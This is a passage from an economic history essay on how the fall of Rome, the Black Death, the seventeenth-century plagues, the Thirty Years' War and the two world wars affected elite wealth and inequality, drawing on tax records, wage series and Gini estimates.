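In lowland Britain, landowners had built hundreds of villas, some with mosaics and heated rooms. Many were already in decline before 400, and by about 450 hardly any were still used as country houses. In 407, a usurper, Constantine III, took troops from Britain to fight on the Continent, and new coins soon stopped arriving in quantity. Within a few decades, Britain had lost its army, coinage and market, its towns had emptied, and its large potteries had closed. No king took over a working Roman administration there.

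Almost nothing is known about the villa owners themselves. The best personal account comes from Saint Patrick, whose father was a town councillor with a small country estate. Raiders took Patrick to Ireland as a slave when he was sixteen. In western Britain, later rulers put up Latin inscriptions and imported Mediterranean wine, so some of them may have descended from Roman landowners, though they would have been rich in a different way from their ancestors.

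Gaul suffered many of the same invasions, but much of its landed class survived, especially in the south. The Visigoths settled there by treaty in 418, and their kings kept Roman law for their Roman subjects and needed literate men to run the administration. But barbarian settlers took a share of many estates. The law of the Burgundians, in the southeast, refers to settlers receiving two-thirds of the land and one-third of the slaves, though historians argue about this as they do about the Italian thirds.

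The career of Sidonius Apollinaris shows how a family could adapt. He was a rich landowner in central Gaul and the son-in-law of an emperor, and in 468 he governed the city of Rome. He then became bishop of Clermont and helped to defend it against the Visigoths, who briefly exiled him when they took over in 475. In 507, his son led men from the region into battle for the Visigoths. About a century after Sidonius, Bishop Gregory of Tours boasted that all but five of the previous bishops of Tours had been his relatives.

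Gaul is therefore a good example of an elite that persisted, at least for a few generations. Its landowners lost their careers in the imperial government and any property they had overseas, but their local estates remained useful to a local king. *Collections* explains that the early empire had only a few hundred senior officials for about 50 million people and left most daily business to landowners in the towns. The bureaucracy grew later, but the towns of Gaul still had people used to running their own affairs, and a bishop could take over much of that work.

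### Ordinary people after the fall

Skeletons provide the main evidence that the end of Roman rule may have improved people's health. Adult height depends partly on food and disease in childhood, and archaeologists can estimate it from the length of the thigh bone. Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten collected data on more than 9,000 people for *The Biological Standard of Living in Europe during the Last Two Millennia* (2005) and found that average heights stagnated under the empire and rose in the fifth and sixth centuries. Monica Giannecchini and Jacopo Moggi-Cecchi (2008) found that men in central Italy averaged about 164 centimeters in the Roman period, compared with about 167 before and after it.

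There are several possible reasons. With fewer people on the land, families could keep more animals and eat more meat and milk. Fewer children grew up in crowded towns, where infections spread easily. Tenants may also have kept more of the harvest once tax collectors and distant landlords stopped taking a share. Wickham thinks peasants in many regions gained independence as aristocrats became poorer, which would fit this last explanation.

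But taller skeletons do not show which of these happened, or whether living conditions caused the change. Migrants from northern Europe may have been taller to begin with. Archaeologists can often date a cemetery only to within a century or so, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the empire's fall from those of the plague that arrived in 541. The average height of adults who received a proper burial also reveals little about the people who starved, fled or died in the wars. Chemical traces in bone can show how much of a person's protein came from animals, but not whether that person had enough to eat.

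Pottery and housing suggest the opposite. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins argues that living standards in the West collapsed. Under the empire, even modest farms in Italy had tiled roofs and good, factory-made tableware. After the empire fell, most people lived under thatch or wood and used fewer and cruder pots, and potters in Britain stopped using the wheel. Ward-Perkins thinks Britain's economy became less sophisticated than it had been before the Roman conquest. He also cites animal bones, which show that cattle grew larger under Roman rule and then shrank again.

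He summarized his view in a graph of "economic complexity" by region. Milanovic turned the graph into estimates of average income by treating its bottom as bare subsistence and scaling the rest to match a separate estimate for the year 300.

| Average income, as a multiple of subsistence | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Italy | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.13 |
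| North Africa | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Aegean | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| Levant, including Egypt | 1.29 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.29 |

If the average income is *a* times subsistence, the highest possible Gini is (*a* − 1) / *a*. Milanovic estimates that the average for the whole region in 700 was 1.15 times subsistence, so the Gini could not have been above 0.13 unless many people lived below subsistence. It was more than 0.4 in the second century, and Milanovic says that such a large fall would have no historical precedent. He suggests that the true average income may have been somewhat higher.

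The calculation also depends on Ward-Perkins's side of the argument being right, because it treats the loss of pottery, coins and tiles as a loss of income. If peasants were eating better, as their height might suggest, average income was further above subsistence than the table implies, and the maximum possible inequality was higher. The disappearance of fortunes worth tons of gold is stronger evidence for leveling than any of these Ginis. Ian Morris, in his RANE review of Scheidel, says western Europe took more than a thousand years to return to Roman levels of inequality. Alfani and colleagues' figure of 0.50 for the northern Low Countries around 1500 is consistent with that. They also suggest, speculatively by their own account, that inequality fell so far partly because it had been so high before the collapse.

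### The dispute over collapse and continuity

Ward-Perkins was writing against historians who see these centuries mainly as a transformation. Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971), which did the most to popularize this view, treats the period as creative in religion, art and ideas, and not simply as one of decay. Others, such as Walter Goffart, have argued that Romans and barbarians often settled their claims through negotiation, with less violence than older historians assumed.

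Much of the evidence for continuity has little to do with living standards. *Collections* finds much continuity in language, religion and literature, and a more mixed picture in politics and cities. Latin and the church could survive while farmers lost their tiled roofs. Sidonius's letters and Gregory's family tree show that some educated landowners kept their position, but not how their tenants lived. Ward-Perkins has more relevant evidence about the tenants' lives.

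It is less clear how many people had owned the things that disappeared. Scheidel and Friesen estimate that a middling group of about a tenth of the population, with incomes well above subsistence but below the elite's, received 15% to 25% of all income. They think most physical signs of Roman prosperity, including the remains of solid small farms, reflect spending by the richest tenth. If they are right, the end of good pottery and tiled roofs was a disaster for craftsmen, traders and better-off farmers, but the poorest peasants may have had little of either to lose. Ward-Perkins would reply that so much Roman pottery has been found, and on such humble sites, that its buyers cannot all have been well off.

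The timing of economic decline also varied too much by region for a single verdict on the fall of Rome. Britain's economy collapsed soon after 400, while the eastern provinces prospered into the sixth century. In Italy, Milanovic's figures show the largest drop before 300, from 2.14 times subsistence in AD 14 to 1.35, long before barbarian kings ruled there. Those two numbers come from different methods, so the size of the drop is doubtful, but many other signs of economic activity, such as shipwrecks and lead pollution, also peaked in the first or second century.

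The evidence from skeletons and pottery may be compatible. A peasant family in 550 could have had more milk, fewer infections and lower rent than its ancestors, but also a leaking roof and no market that sold decent jugs. To find out how common this combination was, archaeologists would need well-dated cemeteries and houses from the same places before and after the collapse, and ancient DNA to separate the effects of diet from those of migration.

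## The Black Death, and why the plagues of the 1600s did not level

The Black Death killed roughly half the people of Europe between 1347 and 1352 and left nearly everything they had owned intact. When the Western Roman Empire fell, great landowners lost the courts, markets and open frontiers that kept their rents coming in. A landowner who survived the Black Death, by contrast, still had his fields, his title to them and a ruler to enforce it, but far fewer people to work the land. In this section, "the elite" means such landowners, from English nobles to the rich citizens of Italian towns. After the plague, wealth became more equal in almost every place where historians can measure it. Yet when plague killed about a third of the people of northern Italy in 1630, inequality there kept rising.

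Plague is caused by the bacterium *Yersinia pestis*, which fleas carry from rats to people. Genoese ships brought it from the Crimea to Messina in Sicily in October 1347. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) calculates an average death rate of 40% across 274 places with usable records. *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times* (Alfani) estimates that about half the population of Europe and the Mediterranean died, with 60% as the upper limit. Florence and Venice lost about 60% of their people, while Milan lost relatively few. Neither a city's size nor its trade predicts its death rate, and much of the local variation seems to have been due to chance.

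### Scarce labor and higher wages

At first the plague made most people poorer. Crops stood unharvested and building work stopped. According to Jedwab and colleagues, English prices rose by 27% between 1348 and 1350 and real wages fell by about a fifth. Spanish wages also fell. But in Florence the real wage of an unskilled laborer rose by 87% in the same two years, even though output per person in northern Italy fell slightly.

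Over the following decades, wages rose in most of western Europe as landowners and employers competed for the remaining workers. Unskilled laborers' pay rose faster than craftsmen's. England has the best long record. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, find that England's population halved between 1300 and 1450 while real wages rose substantially. Wages then fell as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. They estimate that English productivity did not grow before 1600, so workers had gained only because there were fewer of them. The gain lasted for generations because the population recovered slowly, taking more than a century, by the same estimates, to replace half of the people lost to a plague.

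These wage series probably exaggerate how well workers did. They come mostly from large building projects and large farms, and they record pay per day, not per year. The English calendar had 20 to 27 holidays that did not fall on a Sunday before 1348, and about 40 by the mid-fifteenth century. Some laborers may have chosen to work less because they could afford to. The historian John Hatcher doubts that a farm laborer could have found 250 days of work a year at the high recorded rates, even if he wanted to. Still, other evidence suggests that the poor became better off. About 41% of English households in 1290 could not afford a modest but respectable standard of living, compared with 22% in 1381.

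### Divided estates and cheap land

Higher wages make incomes more equal, but they do not by themselves take land away from anyone. Alfani attributes the fall in wealth inequality to the deaths of so many owners at once. In much of Europe, law or custom called for partible inheritance, under which a dead man's heirs divided his property among themselves. The plague caused as many of these divisions in a few months as a community would normally see in decades. Many survivors also inherited houses and fields they did not want, or could not work because hired labor had become so expensive. Their sales made property cheap just as laborers had more money, and some families bought land or houses for the first time.

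Mass death could also have concentrated wealth, because a man who outlived his brothers and cousins might inherit from all of them. Judging by the tax records, the division and sale of estates seem to have had a stronger effect. The figures Alfani compiled for single places vary a good deal around Italy's average fall from just over 0.7 to about 0.62 or 0.63.

| Wealth Gini | Before or around the plague | First later figure | Second later figure |
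|---|---|---|---|
| Prato, Tuscany | 0.703 (1325) | 0.487 (1356) | 0.743 (1402) |
| Santa Maria Impruneta, Tuscany | 0.556 (1330) | 0.357 (1350) | |
| Toulouse, France | 0.752 (1335) | 0.606 (1398) | |
| Albi, France | 0.637 (1343) | 0.628 (1357) | |
| Esslingen, Germany | 0.755 (c. 1350) | 0.657 (1400) | 0.627 (1450) |
| Munich, Germany | 0.747 (c. 1350) | 0.659 (1400) | 0.605 (1450) |
| Frankfurt, Germany | 0.766 (c. 1350) | 0.719 (1400) | |

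Prato's Gini coefficient fell by almost a third, rose above its old level within fifty years, and later settled below it. In Piedmont and the German towns, wealth kept becoming more equal until about 1450. Inequality in Albi hardly changed. Santa Maria Impruneta went from about 120 households to 82, so a few deaths or sales could have noticeably changed its Gini, but ten other villages around Florence show the same steep drop in inequality.

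England is a harder case, despite its very good wage records. One estimate puts its income Gini at 0.33 in 1290 and almost the same in 1381. Another puts the 1290 figure at 0.367, which would mean that inequality fell. A provisional study finds that English wealth was more unequal in the 1520s than around 1330. It suggests that inequality may have fallen after the plague and then risen again, but it has no data for the years between.

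In Spain, incomes probably became less equal for about four decades after the plague and then more equal, judging by the available comparisons of laborers' wages with rents and with average income. Before the plague, Spain had been a frontier economy with plenty of land and too few people, so the deaths thinned out towns and markets rather than relieving a shortage of land. Average income fell and did not recover until the late sixteenth century.

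### A worked example of labor scarcity

How much the survivors on each side gain or lose depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. On a medieval farm, it measures how well extra land makes up for missing workers. The elasticity is high if a farmer can turn his wheat fields over to sheep and do nearly as well with one shepherd as he did with ten ploughmen, and low if his grain rots because nobody is there to cut it.

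Suppose an economy produces everything with land and labor, and labor earns 60% of output and land 40%. A plague kills half the workers and half the landowners. No land is lost, so once the surviving owners inherit from the dead, each has twice as much land as before.

The first case is an elasticity of exactly 1. Output then equals land to the power 0.4 times labor to the power 0.6, if both start at 1. When labor falls to 0.5, output falls to 0.66. Labor always receives 60% of output in this case, however scarce it becomes. The workers share that 60% among half as many people, so the wage rises by 32%. The owners share the other 40% among half as many people, so their incomes also rise by 32%, and the ratio of owners' incomes to workers' incomes stays the same.

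With an elasticity of 0.5, output is 1 / (0.4/land + 0.6/labor), which comes to 1 / (0.4 + 1.2), or 0.625. Workers are now so scarce relative to land that labor's share of output rises to 75%. Each worker earns 56% more than before the plague, and each surviving owner earns 22% less, despite having twice the land. The results for two other elasticities follow.

| Elasticity of substitution | Total output | Labor's share | Wage | Income per surviving owner |
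|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −38% | 75% | +56% | −22% |
| 0.6 | −36% | 70% | +49% | −6% |
| 1 | −34% | 60% | +32% | +32% |
| 2 | −32% | 51% | +17% | +65% |

In *How substitutable are fixed factors in production?*, Wilde (2012) used the timing of plague outbreaks to estimate the figure for England before industrialization and found it was significantly less than 1. Jedwab and colleagues give Wilde's later estimate as 0.6, and cite an estimate of 2 for poor countries today. At 0.6, workers gain a great deal and the surviving owners lose only a little, so the leveling comes mostly from workers' gains. At 2, the surviving owners gain far more than the workers do, as they might if machines could easily replace the workers who died.

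Owners' losses also depend on how many of them die. If the plague had killed half the workers but no owners, each owner would have been 34% poorer with an elasticity of 1, and 61% poorer with an elasticity of 0.5. An elite that escapes the disease can therefore lose more per head than one that dies at the same rate as everyone else, because its members have no dead relatives to inherit from.

This is a weakness in a measure that economic historians often use, the rent of an acre divided by the wage of a laborer. In Alfani's simple model, which has an elasticity of 1, this ratio halves whenever the number of workers halves. He also reports that the model of the English economy in Clark's *Microbes and Markets* (2016) predicts a large fall in the ratio on all but the most unrealistic assumptions. But the ratio doesn't account for how many acres each person owns. In the example with an elasticity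 of 1, the rent of an acre falls by 34% and the ratio halves, yet the gap between households is unchanged because each owner has twice as many acres. Such an economy becomes more equal only if the spare land reaches new owners, as it did after the Black Death through partible inheritance and cheap land.

### How many of the rich died, and what they lost

Historians usually treat the Black Death as the best example of an epidemic that killed rich and poor alike. Studies of skeletons show that it was more dangerous to frail people, but frailty depended much more on age than on class. Some evidence suggests that people at the very top of society were a little more likely to survive. J. C. Russell estimated in 1948 that about 27% of the nobles who held land directly from the English king died in the first outbreak, while estimates for England as a whole run as high as 55%. The economic historian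 Neil Cummins used nobles' ages at death to find that plague killed them at a lower rate than other people between 1348 and 1700.

In *The Great Leveler*, as quoted by Alfani, Scheidel writes that English landlords' income from land fell by 20 to 30 percent in the first half of the fifteenth century alone. They were selling grain for less and paying more to have it harvested. Some of the gentry lost their status, while the great lords kept theirs on smaller incomes. Over two generations, three-quarters of noble families were left without heirs.

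Jedwab and colleagues cite counts of the English elite that seem to show an even steeper decline, but these counts are weak evidence of leveling. England had about 200 magnates in 1300 and 60 in 1500, and the number of knights and esquires fell from 3,000 to 1,300. The population fell by a much smaller proportion, from around 5 million to 3 million. But when a noble line died out, its land often went by marriage or inheritance to another noble family, so some of the remaining 60 magnates may have been richer than any of the 200. War and politics over those two centuries may also have contributed to the decline.

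### How landlords and rulers pushed back

Landowners tried to hold wages down by law. In England, a royal ordinance of 1349 ordered workers to accept the wages customary before the plague, and Parliament reinforced it with the Statute of Labourers in 1351. France passed a similar law in 1351. Florence let wages rise in the city but not in the countryside, and fined workers who left their farms for something better. Rural laborers there had to buy food at inflated prices on fixed pay, so for some years they were worse off than before.

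The English law held wages down quite effectively during the 1350s and less and less after that. Landlords as a group wanted low wages, but a landlord with a crop in the field did better by quietly paying more than by letting the crop rot. Workers broke their contracts and moved because the fines were small compared with the extra pay. Landlords also tried to get more labor or fees from their serfs, peasants who were legally tied to an estate. These attempts and high taxes provoked the Peasants' Revolt of 1381.

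The rebels lost, but English serfdom died out anyway. About half the English population, or 2 million people, were serfs in 1300. By 1400 there were around a million, and by 1500 only a few thousand. The historian Mark Bailey, who studied 28 English manors, found that serfs mostly became free by leaving. Few had to rebel or buy their freedom, because another lord nearby needed tenants and would take them without asking about their status.

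Elites also tried to defend their rank through clothing. An English law of 1337 reserved fur for the nobility. By 1363, Parliament had given up on that and allowed fur to nearly everyone except the lowliest laborers. It regulated only which animals each class could wear, with rabbit and cat at the bottom, but people also ignored those rules.

The law did not protect everyone who owned property. Many townspeople blamed Jews for spreading the plague. At least 363 European cities had Jewish communities in 1347, and in about half of them the Jews were killed or driven out. Some towns also seized the victims' property. Many people in these communities were merchants, doctors and lenders, and some were rich. Their wealth gave them some protection where a town depended on their loans or trade, but none once another lender was available nearby.

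Farther east in Europe, landlords imposed or tightened serfdom after 1500, and it lasted until the nineteenth century. Jedwab and colleagues describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky that can account for both the eastern and western outcomes. When workers are scarce, landlords have more reason to coerce them, but workers also have better places to escape to. Western Europe had many towns where they could go, while Poland and Russia had few. Western demand for Polish and Baltic grain also made forced labor more profitable, and eastern rulers who relied on nobles to fight their wars could not easily refuse them control over the peasants. Since the new serfdom came a century and a half after the Black Death, plague can have been at most one of its causes.

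Egypt lost people on a similar scale, but its farms depended on canals and dikes that needed nearly as much upkeep for half the population as for all of it. The system decayed, fields flooded, harvests shrank, and some farmers turned to banditry. The historian Stuart Borsch also contrasts Egypt's landlords with England's. English lords lived on their estates and felt the loss of every tenant, so they made concessions one by one. Egypt's landholders were soldiers of the ruling Mamluk regime who lived in Cairo and drew revenue from land they did not permanently own. They could act together more easily and had less reason to care whether a village would still be productive in twenty years. It is not clear how much ordinary Egyptians lost. Jedwab and colleagues say that real wages in Cairo fell for a century after the Black Death, while Alfani sees them reaching a new peak, although both rely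 on work by Şevket Pamuk and Maya Shatzmiller.

Mexico is an even clearer example of force keeping wages down. After the Spanish conquest, a series of epidemics may have killed more than 80% of the population in the most crowded areas. Labor must have been very scarce, but real wages stayed flat through the sixteenth century because the Spanish compelled people to work. Wages rose only in the early seventeenth century, when employers had to rely more on hiring.

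### The Italian plagues of 1630 and 1656

Plague kept returning to Europe for more than three centuries. Historians know little about how the first few returns affected inequality, but they have good records for the two great Italian epidemics of the seventeenth century. The plague that entered northern Italy with foreign armies in late 1629 killed about two million people there, roughly 35% of the population. Another struck the center and south in 1656–57 and killed between 30% and 43% of the population of the Kingdom of Naples. These death rates are close to those of the Black Death.

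Alfani compares the wealth Ginis of several northern cities around 1600 and 1650. Verona lost more than 60% of its people, Padua nearly as many, and Bergamo 38%. Cherasco, in Piedmont, escaped the disease entirely, so it shows what would probably have happened without plague. Its Gini followed the same trend as those of the other cities. Only Bergamo became more equal. Its Gini fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.715, but had risen to 0.764 by 1700. If deaths alone caused leveling, we would expect Verona and Padua to have leveled more than Bergamo, because they lost a larger share of their people.

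Figures fifty years apart could easily miss a brief change. In Ivrea, another town in Piedmont, tax officials' books of corrections have survived, so the distribution of wealth can be reconstructed at much shorter intervals between 1620 and 1649. Inequality fell there during the plague, but by 1632 it was higher than before. The plagues of the 1600s therefore probably leveled wealth for a year or two in many places, whereas the change after the Black Death was large enough to show up even in much worse records.

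One reason for the difference is entail, a legal rule that passes a family estate undivided from one heir to the next. In the usual Italian form, the *fideicommissum*, a will required the main family property to pass down a chosen line. Each holder could live on the income but could not sell the property or split it among his children. Tuscan families rarely used entail before the Black Death, but it had become commonplace by the second half of the fifteenth century. Alfani sees this as a deliberate adaptation by rich families to recurring plague.

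If an owner of twelve farms died in an epidemic and left four heirs, partible inheritance would give each heir three farms. An heir who lived in town and could not find tenants might then sell his share to a neighbor. Under entail, the eldest would inherit all twelve farms and could not sell any of them. If he died a week later, all twelve would pass to the next in line. The estate would not shrink, and no cheap land would come onto the market for a laborer to buy. Italian law still generally called for partible inheritance, so smaller fortunes continued to be divided.

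Laborers would have had little money to buy land in any case, since wages did not rise. Milan lost about 46% of its people in 1630, and its unskilled workers earned no more afterward. The same was true in Valencia, where a third of the population died in 1647–48, and in Rome after 1656. If these plagues had followed the pattern of the Black Death, wages would have risen. Alfani, drawing on work with the economist Marco Percoco, argues that the plague reduced the demand for labor by about as much as the supply.

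Plague struck nearly all of Europe in the fourteenth century, leaving Italian manufacturers no worse placed than their rivals, but in the seventeenth it was concentrated in the south. England's plagues over that whole century killed the equivalent of 8% to 10% of its population in 1600, and Dutch and English cloth makers were already taking customers from Italian ones. When a northern Italian firm lost its skilled weavers, it could not make fine cloth and so had no work for the unskilled people who carried and washed it. Many of the merchants who organized this trade died. Some surviving merchants concluded that their city's best days were over and put their money into land, which concentrated landownership further.

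In the worked example, with an elasticity of 1, the death of 35% of workers raises the wage by 19%, so the second shock would have had to cut productivity by about 16% to cancel the whole gain. That decline is severe but not implausible for a region that had lost a third of its workforce and much of its export trade. Alfani acknowledges that much of this account is hypothetical, because few historians have studied Italian labor markets after these plagues. The role of entail is better documented, but it explains only why large estates stayed whole, not what happened to wages.

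### When the poor died more often than the rich

By the seventeenth century, plague had also become more of a disease of the poor. Residents of London's richest parishes were less likely to die in the outbreaks between 1560 and 1665. In Nonantola, a small town in northern Italy, people who lived in large groups were at much higher risk in 1630, and the poor lived in the most crowded homes. City governments made this worse. Doctors saw that plague was most common in poor districts and concluded that the poor were spreading it, so officials expelled beggars and confined other poor people in places where they readily caught the disease. A friar who worked among the sick in Genoa in 1656–57 thought the deaths were providential, because God could hardly have fed so many people otherwise.

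This reduced poverty without making poor families better off. In the Republic of Venice, the share of households with no property fell from 3.9% in 1600 to 2.3% in 1650. Among households that did own property, the share with less than a quarter of the median wealth fell from 19.4% to 11.6%. Wages had not risen and estates had not broken up, so Alfani thinks it more likely that many of the poor had died than that they had moved up. He calls this the extermination of the poor, though he finds no evidence that any government intended it.

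The rich died in large numbers too. In 1630, plague killed about 20% of the members of Venice's Great Council, in a state that lost around 40% of its people. In 1656–57, it killed 40% of the members of Genoa's two governing councils. But their heirs inherited their palaces and farms, and the nobles as a group held at least as large a share of the wealth as before.

### Germany and the Thirty Years' War

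Germany had plague at almost the same time, mostly in 1627–29, but its wealth became more equal. The Gini fell from just below 0.68 around 1600 to about 0.62 in 1650 and 0.59 in 1700. Alfani's figures for Italy, based on similar records and the same method, average 0.80. Plague probably killed a smaller share of people in Germany than in northern Italy, so a higher death rate cannot explain the contrast. Germany was also the main battlefield of the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, the most destructive European war before the twentieth century.

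War and plague arrived together, and soldiers carried the disease, so their effects are hard to separate. Alfani, Gierok and Schaff (2022), in *Economic inequality in preindustrial Germany, ca. 1300–1850*, tried to do so using difference-in-differences. They compared the change in inequality in Germany with the change in the Sabaudian State, the territory in and around Piedmont under the House of Savoy. It also belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, and plague affected it in much the same way, but it saw little fighting on its own soil. Whatever plague did to inequality should appear in both places and cancel out, which leaves the effect of the war. They concluded that the war had caused most of the German decline in inequality.

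The method works only if the two places would have followed similar paths without the war, and their economies and laws differed in many ways. In particular, if German families protected their estates by entail less thoroughly than Piedmontese families did, the same plague would have leveled more in Germany, and the method would overstate the war's effect. Still, the finding fits well with the absence of any lasting fall in inequality in the Italian cities, where plague was at least as deadly. It also fits with the destruction in Germany, where armies burned and looted houses, workshops and livestock for thirty years, causing losses that entail could not prevent.

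Inequality in Germany began to rise again around 1700. The researchers argue on VoxEU that without the Black Death and the disasters of the seventeenth century, Germany would have been much more unequal around 1800 than it had been in the late Middle Ages. No other war between the Middle Ages and 1914 is known to have had such a leveling effect. Alfani argues that most of them probably increased inequality because they were paid for with regressive taxes.

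## The two world wars and the fortunes of the rich

The two world wars reduced inequality in many more countries than the Thirty Years' War did. Much of the fall in Western inequality between 1914 and the mid-1970s came during the wars or within a few years of them. "The elite" here means the richest 1% of people by income or wealth, and sometimes a far smaller group within that 1%.

The richest 1% in England owned more than 75% of all wealth in 1900 and less than 20% by 1970 (Cummins 2020, *Hidden Wealth*). Top incomes fell in much the same way. By the 1960s, the top 0.1% received about 2% of all income in each of Japan, France and the United States (Moriguchi and Saez 2010, *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1886–2005*). Most of the rich survived the fighting and kept some of their property, but their share shrank through several channels at once.

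### Destruction and foreign assets

Physical destruction explains less of the fall than one might expect. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), the French economist Thomas Piketty estimates that the First World War destroyed almost nothing in Britain, and that German bombing in the Second World War destroyed property worth less than a tenth of a year's national income. Yet the value of British wealth fell by about four years of national income between 1914 and 1950, roughly as much as in France and Germany, where armies fought on the ground. Bombing also reduces the rich's share of wealth only if they own a larger share of the property that is hit, such as factories and city buildings, than of the property that is spared.

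Foreign assets were much more concentrated among rich families. By Piketty's estimates, British investors owned foreign assets worth nearly two years of national income just before the First World War, and French investors owned more than one year's worth. By 1950 both figures were close to zero. About a quarter of French foreign investment was in Russia, where the Bolsheviks repudiated the debts in 1918. The Allies seized most German property abroad.

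Britain lost its foreign assets mainly by selling them. In the Second World War, the Treasury needed dollars to buy American supplies, so it ordered owners of American shares to hand them over in exchange for sterling, then sold the shares in New York. Britain sold about £1.1 billion of overseas investments during the war. An owner who put the proceeds into government bonds lost wealth only later, if prices rose and the bond payments did not.

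### Inflation

Governments paid for the wars largely by borrowing and creating money, and prices rose. In France they rose about a hundredfold between 1914 and 1950, so a bond's annual payment of 1,000 francs bought in 1950 what 10 francs had bought in 1914. The bond had lost about 99% of its real value without being confiscated. This loss benefited borrowers, the largest of which was the state, so inflation worked like a tax on everyone who had lent it money.

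Germany was the most extreme case. When the government replaced its currency in November 1923, one new mark was worth a trillion old ones. At that rate, its war debts of roughly 150 billion marks were worth about 15 pfennigs. A later law restored a quarter of the original value of mortgages, but much less of the value of most government bonds.

However, inflation erodes savings and bonds whether or not their owners are rich. Suppose two German families each had a net worth of 200,000 marks in 1914. One held it all in bonds, while the other owned a factory worth 400,000 marks and owed 200,000. After 1923, the first family had almost nothing, while the second owned its factory free of debt and was twice as rich as before if the factory had kept its real value. Many who lost their savings were widows, clerks and pensioners, so inflation also widened the gap between the middle class and the owners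 of industry.

In Germany, the income share of the top 1% rose during the First World War and fell with the country's defeat. The economist Fabien Dell estimates from tax records that it went from 18% before the war to 23% in 1917, as firms with military contracts made large profits, and then dropped to about 11% in the 1920s. It is hard to say how much of the drop came from inflation, which had wiped out interest income, and how much from the stronger unions and heavy new taxes that the revolution of 1918 brought.

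### Rents, taxes and wages

Rent control fixed landlords' rents, so inflation eroded their value. After rent strikes in Glasgow in 1915, the British Parliament froze the rents of most working-class homes at their August 1914 level. By 1919 prices had roughly doubled, so the same rent bought about half as much. But many landlords of these homes were shopkeepers and small savers, so rent control probably hurt the top 1% less than the people below them.

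Taxes took income and wealth directly from the rich. In the countries that mobilized for the First World War, the average top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920, while in countries that did not mobilize it rose from 10% to 17%. These figures come from *Taxing the Rich* (2016) by the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, as reported in Hemel's review of the book, *Taxation as Compensation*. English death duties on the largest estates rose from about 10% before the First World War to as much as 80% after the Second. The shipowner Sir John Ellerman died in 1933 with about £1.26 billion in 2015 prices, and Cummins calculates that the government took £654 million of it. James de Rothschild's estate owed 80% in death duties when he died in 1957.

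High taxes matter most after the initial loss. A family might earn 5% a year on its fortune for thirty years, spend none of the income, and then leave everything to an heir. With an income tax of 4% and a death duty of 10%, the heir would receive 3.7 times the original sum, but with the later rates of 60% and 80%, the heir would receive only 0.36 times that sum. Families could avoid some of these taxes, and few paid the top rates on everything. But under the later rates, even a thrifty family would have struggled to rebuild what it had lost.

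Unions grew because employers were short of workers and governments needed to avoid strikes. British membership doubled from about 4 million in 1913 to more than 8 million in 1920, then fell by nearly half by 1933. Stronger unions raised pay at the bottom and middle, which reduces the share of income going to the top even if nobody there loses anything. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the labor shortage that strengthened them.

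### The richest English dynasties

Cummins tried to measure how much the wars cost particular families. He used the official register of estates in England and Wales, which gives the value of what each person left at death, and followed surnames that fewer than 100 people had in 1881. People who share such a rare surname are probably related, so he treated them as a dynasty. He chose the 1,500 dynasties that had left the most between 1892 and 1920, along with a middling group and a poor group. For each war, he compared the inflation-adjusted total left by people who died in about the five years before it with the total for the five years after it.

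| Change in wealth left at death | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| All rare surnames | −38% | −16% |
| 1,500 richest dynasties | −59% | −26% |
| Middling dynasties | +59% | −12% |
| Poor dynasties | more than eightfold rise | +1% |

The First World War figures probably exaggerate the contrast. A surname could enter the richest group because one wealthy member happened to die in 1912, and it would then be unlikely to have an equally large estate after the war. The poor dynasties show the same problem in reverse, since the war can hardly have made them eight times richer. The Second World War comparison is more reliable because Cummins sorted the groups by wealth left two decades earlier. It shows a smaller gap, but the richest still lost the most.

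Cummins calls these losses wartime destruction, but they include the effects of inflation, lower share prices, taxes and gifts to relatives. They also reflect deaths in battle, because a man killed at 25 leaves less than he would have left at 70.

Families may also have concealed some of their wealth. In *The hidden wealth of English dynasties, 1892–2016*, Cummins projected each dynasty's pre-1920 wealth forward at the average after-tax return and compared the result with what its members later declared. His final estimates, published in 2022, show rich families hiding around 35% of their inheritance. "Hidden" here covers legal trusts and gifts as well as tax evasion. The second Duke of Westminster's estate, for instance, was liable for 80% duty in 1953, but his family avoided the tax by putting most of its fortune into a trust. When dynasties rather than individuals are ranked, counting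 hidden wealth removes at least 28% of the measured fall in the top 1%'s share.

In LSE's *English dynasties hiding 35 per cent of inherited wealth*, Cummins says one would have to be "extraordinarily naïve" to think that so many fortunes simply fell just as high inheritance taxes arrived. But his 2020 results suggest that most of the hiding came later. Until about 1950, the richest dynasties declared roughly what he would have predicted, so concealment probably explains little of their wartime losses.

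The top share of wealth can also fall without the rich losing anything. If the rich own 70 and everyone else owns 30, and the others' wealth grows to 280, the top share drops from 70% to 20% although the rich still own 70. *The Hidden Wealth of the English Elite and the Role of War*, an undated seminar abstract by Cummins, argues that England's top share fell only in this way and that war and taxes did nothing to equalize wealth. This claim is hard to reconcile with the losses in his own table, at least for the years around the wars. It is more plausible for the long boom after 1950, when many ordinary families bought homes.

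Many of the same families also stayed near the top. Over the century to 1992, people with the 1,500 richest surnames died on average more than five times as rich as the general population. Cummins and Gregory Clark estimated the correlation between one generation's wealth and the next's, measured by surname, at 0.70 to 0.75. At 0.75, a rich family keeps about 42% of its lead over the average after three generations.

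### Japan

Japan had one of the sharpest falls in inequality on record. *Income distribution in prewar Japan* (Okazaki, 2016) concludes from earlier research that inequality was high and rising before the war. About half the income of the top 1% came from rents, interest and dividends. Among the 5,000 highest taxpayers of 1936, only about 2% were aristocrats and 3% had ties to the holding companies of the *zaibatsu*, family-controlled conglomerates such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi. Most were in trade, manufacturing and finance.

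Moriguchi and Saez used income tax returns, which go back to 1887, to calculate how much each group received.

| Share of all income | 1938 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.01% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
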